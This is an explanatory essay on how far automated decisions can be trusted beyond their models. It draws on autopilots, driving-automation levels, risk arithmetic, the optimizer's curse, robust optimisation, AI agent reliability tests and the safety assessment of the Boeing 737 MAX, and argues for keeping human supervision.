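# How far automated decisions can be trusted beyond their models, and when a human must keep supervising

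## What an automated decision depends on

An automated decision is a choice that a machine makes and carries out without asking a person first. Examples include an autopilot moving an aircraft's control surfaces, a driving system braking or changing lanes, and a trading program buying or selling shares. No machine can store a full description of the world, so each relies on a model, which is a representation of its situation and the effects of its actions. Engineers write some models by hand as equations and rules, and create others through machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit a large body of data.

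Every model leaves things out, and most omissions are harmless. An autopilot, for example, does not need to represent the cabin menu. Other omissions leave an unmodelled risk, which is a possible harm whose cause or course the model does not represent. A machine cannot predict such a risk or weigh it against others, which is one reason airliners still carry pilots and most cars that can steer themselves still need an attentive driver.

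### Once round the loop

An automated decision has five steps. The system senses something, estimates its situation, predicts what its actions would do, chooses an action and carries it out, then measures again. AOPA's *How it works*, an explainer from the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, compares an autopilot to a pilot's body, in which the eyes see the aircraft bank, the brain works out a correction, and the muscles move the controls and feel the result. Even altitude hold, the autopilot mode that keeps an aircraft level at a constant height, contains several models, though it is about the simplest case.

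Altitude hold depends on a sensor that measures air pressure, which falls as the aircraft climbs. *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the mode as holding the barometric pressure at which the pilot engaged it. Converting pressure to altitude requires a standard-atmosphere formula and a setting for the local pressure that day. Near sea level, an error of one inch of mercury in that setting shifts the displayed altitude by roughly 1,000 feet. An aircraft holding altitude on an old setting slowly descends as it flies towards lower pressure, while its altimeter reading stays the same.

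Next comes a comparison. The autopilot subtracts the estimated altitude from the one it has to hold and, as Stephens, in *How does altitude hold work on an aircraft autopilot?*, explains, corrects the difference by pitching the nose up or down. A bare-bones version of the rule looks like this:

pitch command = a × (target altitude − estimated altitude) − b × climb rate

Here a and b are constants that engineers tune for the aircraft. If a is 0.02 degrees per foot, an aircraft flying level 50 feet below its target altitude gets a command of one degree nose-up. As it begins to climb, the second term reduces the command, so the aircraft approaches its target altitude gradually instead of overshooting it.

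This formula contains an implicit prediction that raising the nose makes the aircraft climb. That holds only while the engine supplies enough power. When power is short, raising the nose slows the aircraft, and at too low a speed the wing stalls, meaning that it loses much of its lift. The FAA warns pilots that if they let the autopilot level off after a descent and forget to restore cruise power, the autopilot will keep raising the nose to hold altitude until the aircraft stalls. This can happen even when the autopilot follows the formula correctly, because the formula has no term for thrust.

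Airliner autopilots make some predictions explicitly. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), guidance for manufacturers, covers altitude capture, a mode that ends a climb or descent at a chosen altitude. The mode engages when the computed flight path will meet that altitude.

An automated choice between actions depends on someone's judgment about which harm is worse. If an airliner in altitude hold picks up too much speed, climbing would slow it down but would also take it off the level that air traffic controllers assigned, perhaps towards other traffic. The FAA prefers that the autopilot stay level while the excess is small, but it may climb once the excess passes a threshold, for example six knots above the maximum operating speed. People weighed the danger of overspeed against the danger of collision long before the flight, and the autopilot only compares the aircraft's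 speed with the threshold they chose.

Finally, small electric motors called servos move the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the aircraft. Even this step depends on assumptions, including that nobody else is pushing on the controls. The FAA tells pilots never to "help" an engaged autopilot by pressing on them. The autopilot responds to the extra force as if flying conditions had changed. It adjusts the trim, which normally takes steady load off the controls, to oppose the pilot, sometimes as far as the trim will go. In "more than a few events", according to the FAA, this led to total loss of control and a crash.

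An automated car repeats the same loop with much larger models. Software that learned from labelled images estimates which pixels show a pedestrian, other software predicts where the pedestrian will be in two seconds, and a planner picks a path. Something can be missing in more places, and the gaps are harder to find because no engineer wrote the learned parts line by line.

### What an autopilot leaves to the pilot

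An autopilot does only part of a pilot's job. The FAA describes these systems as assisting the crew in "basic control and tactical guidance", and its definition does not include flight planning. On an airliner, another computer, the flight management system, does part of the planning. According to IEEE, the engineers' association, that computer holds the route and a database of the aircraft's performance, and produces the target altitudes, speeds and headings that the autopilot follows. The pilots do the rest. The Morgridge Institute's *How does autopilot work?* lists navigating, talking to controllers, and planning for bad weather and emergencies among the tasks an autopilot frees a pilot to do.

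An autopilot follows only the mode it is set to. If it is set to hold a heading, it will fly that heading "until fuel starvation", in the FAA's phrase, regardless of the route the pilot has programmed. Most autopilots in light aircraft cannot move the throttle. Many airliners have a separate automatic thrust function, but the FAA still expects pilots to watch the engines and be ready to step in.

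An autopilot also disconnects when its inputs stop making sense. The FAA lists system failures, sensor failures and unusual accelerations among the causes. IEEE adds that monitoring circuits detect a "hardover", in which a fault drives a control surface hard to one side, and disconnect the autopilot before the loads become dangerous. Because a pilot must then immediately fly by hand, US rules require a warning light and a sound distinct from every other warning in the cockpit.

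This safeguard reacts only to equipment faults and to readings that look wrong, and in the stall described above, every reading was right. The FAA acknowledges that many existing systems had no way to keep the aircraft within its normal speed range, and that some stay engaged until the aircraft slows to a stall. Its rules now require a way to keep the aircraft within that range. The FAA also warns that when ice builds up on the wings, an autopilot's corrections can hide the change in handling from the crew.

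Pilots also do not always notice in time that something has gone wrong. The FAA (2022) describes an incident that US accident investigators examined in 1991. An airliner was cruising at about 31,000 feet when the crew saw that failure lights for the inertial navigation system had come on. They checked their instruments and found the aircraft already in a steep bank to the right. It lost nearly 10,000 feet and approached supersonic speed before they recovered, but nobody was hurt.

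### Known and unknown unknowns

Gusts of wind and an empty fuel tank can both ruin a flight, but an autopilot's model may account for only the gusts. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) uses the standard terms "known unknowns" for uncertain aspects of the world that a computer can reason about explicitly, and "unknown unknowns" for aspects that its models do not capture.

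Gusts are a known unknown. Nobody can predict when the next one will hit, but engineers know roughly how strong and how frequent gusts are. They can model gusts as random disturbances, give each strength a probability and test the design against them. The FAA's guidance likewise classifies light and moderate gusts, through which the aircraft stays under control, as "normal" conditions. Large gusts, which may briefly put the aircraft out of control, are "rare normal" conditions, which the manufacturer must also consider.

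Fuel is an unknown unknown for altitude hold. Whether the flight reaches a runway depends on fuel, but the altitude-hold loop has no variable that represents it, so the loop runs the same way with full tanks as with ten minutes of fuel left.

"Unknown" here means missing from a particular model, so low fuel can be unknown even though any pilot can read the gauge. A human is most useful when something missing from the model is obvious to them, though there are also things that neither the model nor the human accounts for. An unknown factor need not be rare, since the model includes violent gusts, which are rare, but omits low fuel, which is a routine concern.

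People can also reason soundly from what they see and still miss something important. *Can Robots Be Trusted?*, a 2015 essay in ACM Ubiquity, describes a driver who sees a heavy man climbing over a bridge railing, stops the car and drags him back, thinking he is attempting suicide. The driver then looks over the edge and sees a runaway trolley heading for five children. The man had meant to throw himself in front of it.

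### Operating conditions and human roles

No model is good everywhere, so makers state where a system is meant to work. For cars, this is called the operational design domain, which ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, describes as the specific conditions for which a driving system is designed. A domain might be motorways in dry weather at speeds below 60 kilometres per hour. In aviation, according to the FAA, the manuals for many aircraft discourage or forbid using altitude hold in moderate or severe turbulence, and autopilots have a minimum height for use.

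A domain limits what the model has to cover, but does not guarantee that the model covers all of it. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), vehicle rules from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), describes the more advanced driving systems as able to manage all situations "reasonably expected" within their domain. A hazard that nobody reasonably expected can still occur inside the domain, for example on a dry motorway at 50 kilometres per hour.

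The human's role depends on how much the system can do. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), according to who performs which part of the driving. A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, not the car, so one person can hold different roles in a single trip. It also describes the role the design gives people, even if they don't perform it. A driver who neglects to watch the road while using cruise control is still the driver.

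At level 2 of driving automation, the human is a supervisor, much like a pilot with the autopilot on. The system steers and controls the speed, while the driver watches continuously, ready to intervene without being asked. UNECE says the driver remains responsible throughout because these systems are not designed to handle every situation and may fail to recognise some conditions.

At Level 3, the human becomes a fallback user. The system does all the driving inside its domain, and the person may stop watching the road but must take over when the system issues a takeover request. The person is still needed because driving and coping with the end of driving are distinct functions (SAE International, 2016). A system may be able to follow a motorway but unable to bring the car to safety after a fault or when the motorway ends. If the fallback user does not respond, SAE International's 2021 edition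 allows for the system to do something cruder, such as stop in the lane.

Level 4 vehicles require no human intervention within their domain, according to AVSC, an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety. If such a vehicle cannot continue, it has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, which means a stable state such as being stopped. SAE International gives the example of a complete power failure. Level 5 vehicles have no domain limits.

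People in these roles differ in what they can do about an unmodelled risk. A supervisor who is paying attention can brake for a hazard that the system has missed. A fallback user who is reading a book will not see that hazard, and can help only if the system detects some sign of it early enough for a takeover request to be useful. At level 4 there is no human check on board. Each higher level therefore depends more on the model and on the system's ability to detect when the model has failed.

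### The two questions

An incomplete model does not necessarily make a machine's decisions untrustworthy. ACM Ubiquity holds that the models behind automated decisions will inevitably be incomplete, but that machines are still likely to decide better on average than people in critical situations because they can take in more information and process it faster. Dietterich made this problem central to his 2016 presidential address to the main scientific society for AI, arguing that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world.

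Regulators are now deciding when a human must stay involved and in which role. UN News (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had adopted global rules under which automated driving must match or exceed a competent human driver. One of the legal texts, draft Regulation 185, is still pending. According to the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted six months after the notice of 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the participating parties object. In its response, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, asks regulators to make the role of the "driver" or "fallback user" clear and consistent across countries. The worry behind that request predates automated cars. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating the easy parts of a job leaves people with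 the hardest parts and less practice at doing them.

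## Why a decision is only as reliable as its model

The argument for keeping a person in charge of an automated system usually starts from the system's model. The system chooses by comparing what its model predicts for each action it could take. Anything missing from the model does not affect those predictions, so it cannot count for or against any action. Every model is missing something that could cause harm. The argument concludes that some real dangers do not affect the system's choice, and that its own estimate of its risk omits them.

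The first two steps roughly describe how planning software works. The third needs a reason, because an engineer might hope to complete the model one day. The conclusion is much weaker than the claim that a machine can handle only the risks its model contains, though the two are easy to confuse. Altitude hold is a counterexample to the stronger claim. Its formula has no term for passengers walking to the back of the cabin, yet the autopilot corrects the change in height they cause.

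### Why nobody can finish the model

Dietterich gives two reasons. The first is that the list of things to include has no end. A car's engine will start only if it has fuel, a charged battery, working parts and no potato in the tailpipe. Nobody can list every precondition of an action, which AI researchers call the qualification problem. Nobody can list every consequence either, which they call the ramification problem. An autopilot that raises the nose also slows the aircraft, which changes how the controls respond, how much fuel the flight burns and when it reaches the next controller's airspace. At some point the designer has to stop listing and guess which omissions are harmless.

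The second reason would hold even if someone could finish the list. For models that learn from data, Dietterich sums up the theory in a rough rule:

error rate ∝ model complexity ÷ amount of training data

By this rule, a model ten times as complex needs ten times as much data to stay equally accurate. Without more data, the more complex model can do worse than the simple one, even on cases the simple one handled well. Adding facts by hand carries a similar risk, because any new fact may be wrong and the program may draw further wrong conclusions from it. Dietterich still recommends larger models. In 2017, he thought AI systems failed mainly because they had "a model of almost nothing".

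So gaps will remain. What matters is how often a system meets something outside its model, and how badly things then go.

### How a gap enters the arithmetic

Planning software typically picks the action with the lowest expected loss. For each action a, it computes

expected loss of a = sum over all modelled states s of P(s) × L(a, s)

where P(s) is the probability of state s, and L(a, s) is the loss from taking action a in that state. Take an automated car behind a slow lorry. Its model has two states: the oncoming lane is clear, with probability 0.999, or another vehicle is coming, with probability 0.001. Waiting costs 2 units of delay in both states. Overtaking costs nothing if the lane is clear and 1,000 if it isn't, which averages out at 1, so the car overtakes.

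Suppose that lorries on this road sometimes slow down because they are about to turn across the overtaking lane, and that the model has no such state. If this happens with probability 0.002 and also has a loss of 1,000, the true expected loss of overtaking is about 3, and the car should have waited. The calculation doesn't reveal the mistake, because the probabilities of the modelled states add up to one and leave no share for anything else. A designer could add a state called "something else", but would have to give it a probability and a loss without knowing what it is.

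The same gap distorts any estimate of the system's overall risk. If q is the probability that the situation lies outside the model, then

true risk = (1 − q) × modelled risk + q × risk outside the model

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this formula to scientific reports on unlikely catastrophes, with q as the chance that a report's argument is flawed. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

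Here is the same sum for a machine, with invented numbers. Engineers calculate a risk of disaster of 10^-7 per hour (one in ten million) from everything in the model. The system also has a 10^-5 chance (one in 100,000) each hour of meeting a situation outside the model, and one such situation in ten ends in disaster. These situations add 10^-6 to the hourly risk, so the true risk is about eleven times the calculated one.

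| Change to the system | True risk per hour | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 × 10^-6 | – |
| Modelled risk ten times lower | 1.01 × 10^-6 | 8% |
| Half as many disasters outside the model | 0.60 × 10^-6 | 45% |
| Situations outside the model ten times rarer | 0.20 × 10^-6 | 82% |

Making the model of the known part ten times better might take years and removes only about 8% of the risk. Preventing half the disasters outside the model, whether with an extra safety margin or an alert pilot, removes 45%.

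Very strict targets make the problem harder. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FAA aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. If one unmodelled situation in ten ends in disaster, meeting that target requires q to be below 10^-8 per hour, which means fewer than one such situation in 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years, of continuous flying. No test programme for a new design runs that long, and q cannot be calculated from the model, because it is the probability that the model does not apply.

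Some evidence suggests that q is rarely negligible. Ord and colleagues say a sound argument needs an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is nearly 3 in 1,000. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also mention a search routine in Java's standard libraries, where a bug that appears only with very large lists went unnoticed for nine years. Papers and general-purpose code get less checking than flight software, so these rates do not apply to it directly, but they make a q of one in a billion hard to believe without strong evidence.

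An incomplete model can overstate risk as well as understate it. The error matters little when the modelled risk is high. If a system already fails 10% of the time, a small q might change the figure to 10.001%. But when the modelled risk is one in ten million, the true risk can be lower by at most one in ten million and higher by far more. Although q never reaches zero, a system could still pass if the remaining doubt is small enough to accept. Ord and colleagues say that a second, independent argument for safety reduces that doubt, because both arguments would have to be flawed at once.

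### Why optimisation lands on the model's errors

A system that searches for the best action runs into errors in its model more often than chance would suggest. One reason is that the best solution often lies at the edge of what the constraints allow, where Dietterich thinks the model is most likely to be wrong. For example, a flight planner that minimises fuel will load only the minimum reserve. If the wind forecast is slightly off, that plan will run into trouble before one that carries more fuel.

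Another reason is that choosing the option with the best estimate tends to select estimates with favorable errors. Suppose a navigation program compares ten routes that all actually take 30 minutes, and its estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of three minutes. It picks the route with the shortest estimate, which averages about 25.4 minutes. With 100 such routes, the shortest estimate averages about 22.5 minutes, so the wider search increases the error without shortening the drive.

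Smith and Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages. Here it implies that the average of the smallest estimate is never larger than the smallest of the average estimates. In the route example, all the routes are equally good, so the driver is only wrong about how long the trip will take. If the program estimates danger instead of time, it tends to favour the option whose danger it most underestimates.

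Good test scores do not guarantee that a model correctly estimates the benefit of new decisions. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities to improve their chances of finding work, and designed it so that no assignment could beat a random one. A standard method, which uses a predictive model both to choose the assignments and to judge them, still reported employment gains of around 60%. Bastani and colleagues show that this kind of error can survive even when the model is accurate on held-out data and its probabilities are well calibrated. Those tests use past decisions, while the optimiser chooses decisions unlike the past ones, for which the model had little data. The simulation does not show that real placement programs fail, and one team behind such a program has since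 measured gains without relying on a model.

*Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) gives a bound that separates a bad model from a bad search. If the model's estimate of every option is within ε of the truth, and the search finds an option within δ of the best estimate, then

loss compared with the best option ≤ 2ε + δ

The model's error counts twice because the system may overrate the option it picks and underrate the one it should have picked. If the model error ε is three minutes and the search error δ is one, the driver loses at most seven minutes, and a perfect search would only lower this to six. More computing power reduces δ but not ε. The bound also requires ε to cover the model's error on every option, including those nobody has tried, and an average error on test data cannot establish that.

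Physical designs have the same weakness. In a later talk, *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) describes engineered systems as "robust yet fragile". Optimising for cost or weight produces a design that withstands the hazards its engineers listed, but has so little margin that a small change in conditions can cause a new kind of failure.

### Protection against causes that nobody named

A designer can guard against an effect without knowing what will cause it. Airliners, for example, carry more fuel than the planned route needs, and the extra fuel works just as well for a closed runway as for a leak. The claim that a machine handles only modelled risks is therefore too strong.

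Safety margins do this most directly. Dietterich describes the usual method as listing the known hazards, putting a margin around each and optimising only within what is left. An automated car that keeps two metres away from a cyclist has room for a gust, a pothole or a slipped pedal, even if no engineer thought of the pothole. But the margin assumes that the car recognises the cyclist and that the unexpected event moves neither of them by more than two metres. A margin can also hide problems. Dietterich imagines a pedestrian who sees a car coming and jumps out of the way, after which the car records no problem because it measured a gap of at least two metres.

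Feedback can correct for an even wider range of causes. Altitude hold corrects a 50-foot drop in the same way whether a downdraught or a shift in cargo caused it. It fails if the sensor measures the wrong thing, as with an outdated pressure setting, or if the correction doesn't have its usual effect, as when the engine lacks power.

Redundancy means having more than one way to do a job. Dietterich's example is SATzilla, a program that solves logic problems by choosing among several solvers. It solved 92% of a 1,490-problem benchmark within the time limit, compared with 80% for the best single solver, without explicitly accounting for its uncertainty about which solver was best. But a driving system can't check its reading of the road the way a logic solver can check a proposed solution.

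Redundancy also depends on the parts failing independently. If two computers each fail in one hour out of 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both, such as a shared software bug, both fail about once in 10,000 hours. Spare parts also help only if the system uses them. An automatic trim function on Boeing's 737 MAX acted on a single sensor's reading, although the aircraft had two.

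Robust optimisation allows for errors in the model when choosing an action. The designer gives each of the model's numbers a range and imagines an adversary who picks the worst values within those ranges. The system then chooses the action that does best against this adversary. Dietterich warns that, with no further limit, this often produces a very poor plan, because the adversary makes everything go wrong at once. The remedy is to give the adversary a budget, which caps the total amount by which all the numbers together may differ from the model's.

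Fuel planning shows how a budget works. Suppose that a headwind could require up to 300 kilograms of extra fuel, waiting to land up to 500, and a diversion to another airport up to 900. An unlimited adversary uses all three, so the aircraft must carry 1,700 extra kilograms. If the budget allows only one full setback, the worst case is the diversion, at 900 kilograms. A budget of two raises it to 1,400. By trying different budgets, the planner can see how much fuel each extra degree of safety adds. The 900 kilograms would also cover an 800-kilogram leak that nobody considered, but not a 2,000-kilogram one, because the reserve depends on the setbacks, ranges and budget that people chose and on the equations they wrote to convert setbacks into fuel.

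Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, changes what the system tries to minimise. Ordinary planning looks at the average loss over all outcomes, while CVaR is the average over the worst share of them, such as the worst 10%. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, define it for a loss Z and a share α as

CVaR = the minimum over all thresholds w of: w + (1/α) × average of max(Z − w, 0)

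Suppose a delivery drone can take a short route with a 5% chance of a crash, which counts as a loss of 100, or a long route with a certain loss of 8. Ordinary planning picks the short route because its average loss is only 5. A planner that minimises CVaR, here the average loss over the worst 10% of outcomes, picks the long route. Half of the short route's worst 10% of outcomes are crashes, so its CVaR is 50, compared with 8 for the long route. Choosing the long route raises the average loss by 3 per trip. In Dietterich's example, which measures returns instead of losses, switching to CVaR raised the average of the worst 10% from 3.06 to 3.94 but gave up much of the chance of a very high return.

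Chow and colleagues proved that this kind of caution also protects against certain errors in the model. Minimising CVaR at 10% is equivalent to minimising the average loss against an adversary who may multiply the model's probabilities by up to ten. In the drone example, the adversary raises the chance of a crash from 5% to 50%, which makes the average loss 50, the same as the CVaR. In a task with many steps, the limit of ten applies to the product of the multipliers along the whole path, so the adversary cannot multiply by ten at every step.

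The proof also shows that the method cannot account for outcomes missing from the model. The adversary can only multiply the model's probabilities, so an outcome with probability zero stays at zero. If the drone's model has no state for a new power line across the route, CVaR gives the power line no more weight than ordinary planning does. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) minimises the worst CVaR over a set of models instead of one, but someone has to fix that set in advance.

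Margins, feedback and redundancy can handle causes nobody named, as long as those causes act through something the design measures or limits. Robust optimisation can too, when it leaves physical slack such as spare fuel. CVaR mainly protects against wrong probabilities for outcomes the model already includes.

### The objection from general-purpose models

Dietterich's argument dates from a time when most AI systems did one narrow job. His group had trained a program to sort photographs of stream insects into 54 categories, and it was right about 90% of the time. The United States alone has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects, but on its own the program had to put every picture into one of the 54 categories, including pictures of leaves.

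In his 2024 talk, Dietterich distinguishes what a system can represent from what its designers know about and from everything that is possible. A narrow system can represent only its task. Today's large general-purpose models learn from vast amounts of text and images, and he says they can represent nearly everything people know, although what they have learned may be unreliable. Such a model can bring up the potato in the tailpipe even if nobody listed it. This is a serious objection to the third step of the argument, because q could become very small for every hazard that people have written about.

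Tests of AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools, give the objection some support. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. When they made tools time out or return errors with a probability of 20%, most models did almost as well as without the faults. But the same agents often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on another, and many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The newer models were far more accurate than the older ones but only slightly more reliable. The study used one software set-up for each of its two benchmarks, so agents might do better with other set-ups.

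*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the same weakness on questions most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in groups of four closely related ones. On a single try, the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and related questions, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Yet all five could solve every group when given several tries, so they had the ability but did not apply it every time.

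These figures do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The test also leaves out tools and software that might catch a mistake. Still, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which a self-driving car needs to see the road, and extra reasoning helped much less on those problems than on text.

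In the risk formula, a broad model moves situations from the second term to the first. The model now covers them, but it may still handle them wrongly. The earlier system had a true risk of 1.1 × 10^-6 per hour. If a broad model makes unmodelled situations ten times rarer, their contribution falls from 10^-6 to 10^-7. The system is then safer overall as long as the modelled risk, which was 10^-7, stays below 10^-6, so the broad model could be nearly ten times worse on familiar cases and still be an improvement. Testing is needed to establish whether a particular model meets that condition, and an average score on single tries is not enough.

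A system that has information about a hazard also needs a way to detect it. A language model can explain what happens when an aircraft runs out of fuel, but an autopilot connected to it still needs a fuel reading. Training the model on more text also wouldn't give it information about hazards that nobody has encountered yet.

### People have incomplete models too

Pilots and drivers also act on incomplete models, and their lists of preconditions are no more complete than a machine's. If an incomplete model were enough to disqualify a decision-maker, it would disqualify everyone, so it is more useful to compare what people's models leave out with what the machine's leaves out.

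With the earlier numbers, situations outside the model cause disasters at a rate of 10^-6 per hour. A supervisor who prevents half of them lowers that rate by 5 × 10^-7 per hour. But supervisors also make mistakes, for example by taking over from a system that was working properly. If such mistakes cause disasters at a rate above 5 × 10^-7 per hour, the system is safer without that supervisor. We can't determine whether they do just from the fact that the model is incomplete.

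Some organisations manage dangerous technology unusually well despite incomplete knowledge. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) reviews research on teams that run nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and electricity grids. These teams assume that their system can fail in ways they have never seen, and they investigate near misses. They include people with different kinds of expertise, so that they consider more than one explanation for an odd event, and they practise improvising. Anyone who sees a problem can halt operations.

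The practices of high-reliability organisations are habits that people build over years, and putting a human next to a machine does not create them. The US cruiser Vincennes had a trained crew and Aegis, an automated defence system, when it shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, killing everyone on board. The Navy adopted those practices on its Aegis cruisers only afterwards.

Whether people can catch a system's errors also depends on how much time they have. When the South Wales police used face recognition at 15 public events, the system correctly flagged 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich thinks that careful staff could check such alarms at an event, but that an officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, would not have time to.

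### The version that survives

An automated system compares its options using only what its model represents, and its estimate of risk is valid only if the model fits the situation. Machines do survive surprises that their models leave out, so a decision can be more reliable than its model. But when the model does not fit, safety depends on margins, feedback, backups or people, and each of these has limits that performance on familiar cases does not reveal.

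This applies to broad learned models as well as narrow ones, though a broad model may encounter far fewer situations that it cannot represent. It does not make human control automatically better, since that depends on how many of the machine's misses a person catches and how much harm they add. A manufacturer that has shown a modelled risk of 10^-7 per hour has not shown that the system is that safe, because the figure leaves out how often the model fails to apply and what happens when it fails.

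## How risks are left out when a system is designed

Before an automated system enters service, engineers estimate its modelled risk in a safety analysis. The most developed form of this analysis is the one used for airliners. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current US guidance for makers of large aircraft, describes a process that starts by listing what each system does and ends with evidence that every dangerous failure identified is rare enough. The analysis can leave out a risk at any stage of this process.

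### From a list of functions to a number

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers first list the aircraft's functions, such as slowing it on the runway or showing the pilots their airspeed. For each function, they consider what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly. They then rate the severity of each failure, and the rating determines how often that failure is allowed to happen.

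| Rating | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 10^-3 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work | about 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths | about 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10^-9 |

Last, the manufacturer has to show that the design complies. Engineers test it and work out what would happen if each part failed. They also use fault trees, which work back from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

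The figure of 10^-9 goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a ceiling of 10^-7 per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10^-9 per hour. The limit therefore applies to each failure condition separately. An aircraft with 1,000 of them, each at its limit, would have ten times the risk the regulators meant to allow. The FAA says the values are not accident-rate goals, and keeps them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

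### Where a risk drops out

Engineers can't rate a hazard they haven't thought of. The FAA relies on "experienced engineering judgment" to make the list of hazards complete, and engineers are allowed to leave out a failure if any knowledgeable person would conclude that it would not occur. Analysis of individual parts usually covers only the main ways each part fails, so it can miss, for example, an intermittent short circuit that hides a fault from the monitor meant to catch it.

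The same gap appears in much simpler systems. *Computer says what?* (2017), an article from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, describes a United Airlines program for freeing four seats on a full flight. The program had staff offer $800 to anyone willing to leave. When nobody accepted, it picked the four least valuable passengers by measures such as ticket price and loyalty points. The episode ended with airport police forcibly removing a passenger. The FCA thinks the designers probably hadn't considered that a passenger might still refuse, and that flight crew might have spotted the problem.

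Assuming that failures are independent is another weak point, because a shared cause, such as a fluid leak, can disable both the main system and its backup. The FAA asks manufacturers to look for such causes in equipment installed side by side, in outside events such as bird strikes, and in shared design or maintenance errors. If a manufacturer cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats them as one failure.

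The analysis contains no error rate for pilots. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability that a crew will make a mistake. Specialists instead judge whether pilots would recognise a failure and could deal with it without excessive workload. If so, the analysis may treat the correct response as certain, which amounts to setting the probability of pilot error to zero.

Estimates of failure rates often come from similar equipment already in service. The FAA expects manufacturers to allow for differences in design, use and environment, but somebody has to decide which differences matter. If nobody can validate an important assumption, the FAA asks for extra caution in the analysis or the design.

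### The Boeing 737 MAX

Several of these gaps contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. The FAA (2020) explains that these engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). At such angles, the control column felt lighter than US rules allow when a pilot pulled it back.

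Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, at a high angle of attack to push the nose down and make the column feel heavier. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

MCAS took its reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Pilots could counter MCAS with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, it moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches. Because MCAS did not account for how far the stabiliser had already moved, several commands could add up to more than the pilots could overcome by pulling on the column.

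Boeing did foresee that MCAS might activate by mistake. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report from the US accident investigators, Boeing listed this hazard and rated it "major" in normal flight. The rating depended on four assumptions about pilots:

- They would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with ordinary control movements.
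- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the force on the column.
- They would follow the procedures they had memorised.

Boeing tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column get heavier. But Boeing did not simulate the cause, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, so the tests included none of the other warnings that such a fault sets off. Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had never tested repeated activations either, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

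Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to an MCAS failure within four seconds, taking one to recognise it and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move it just over one degree in that time. If the pilot did not intervene, it could move it 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by the FAA and other countries' regulators, traces the four seconds to FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The reviewers found no studies to support the figures. A NASA study had measured substantially longer response times among working airline pilots, even for events they expected.

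One MCAS failure had a "hazardous" rating, which limited its probability to 10^-7. To meet that limit, Boeing's analysis multiplied the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed probability that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight range. A failure probability of 10^-4 was then low enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered the 1 in 1,000 figure a tool for choosing flight tests, unsuited to this calculation.

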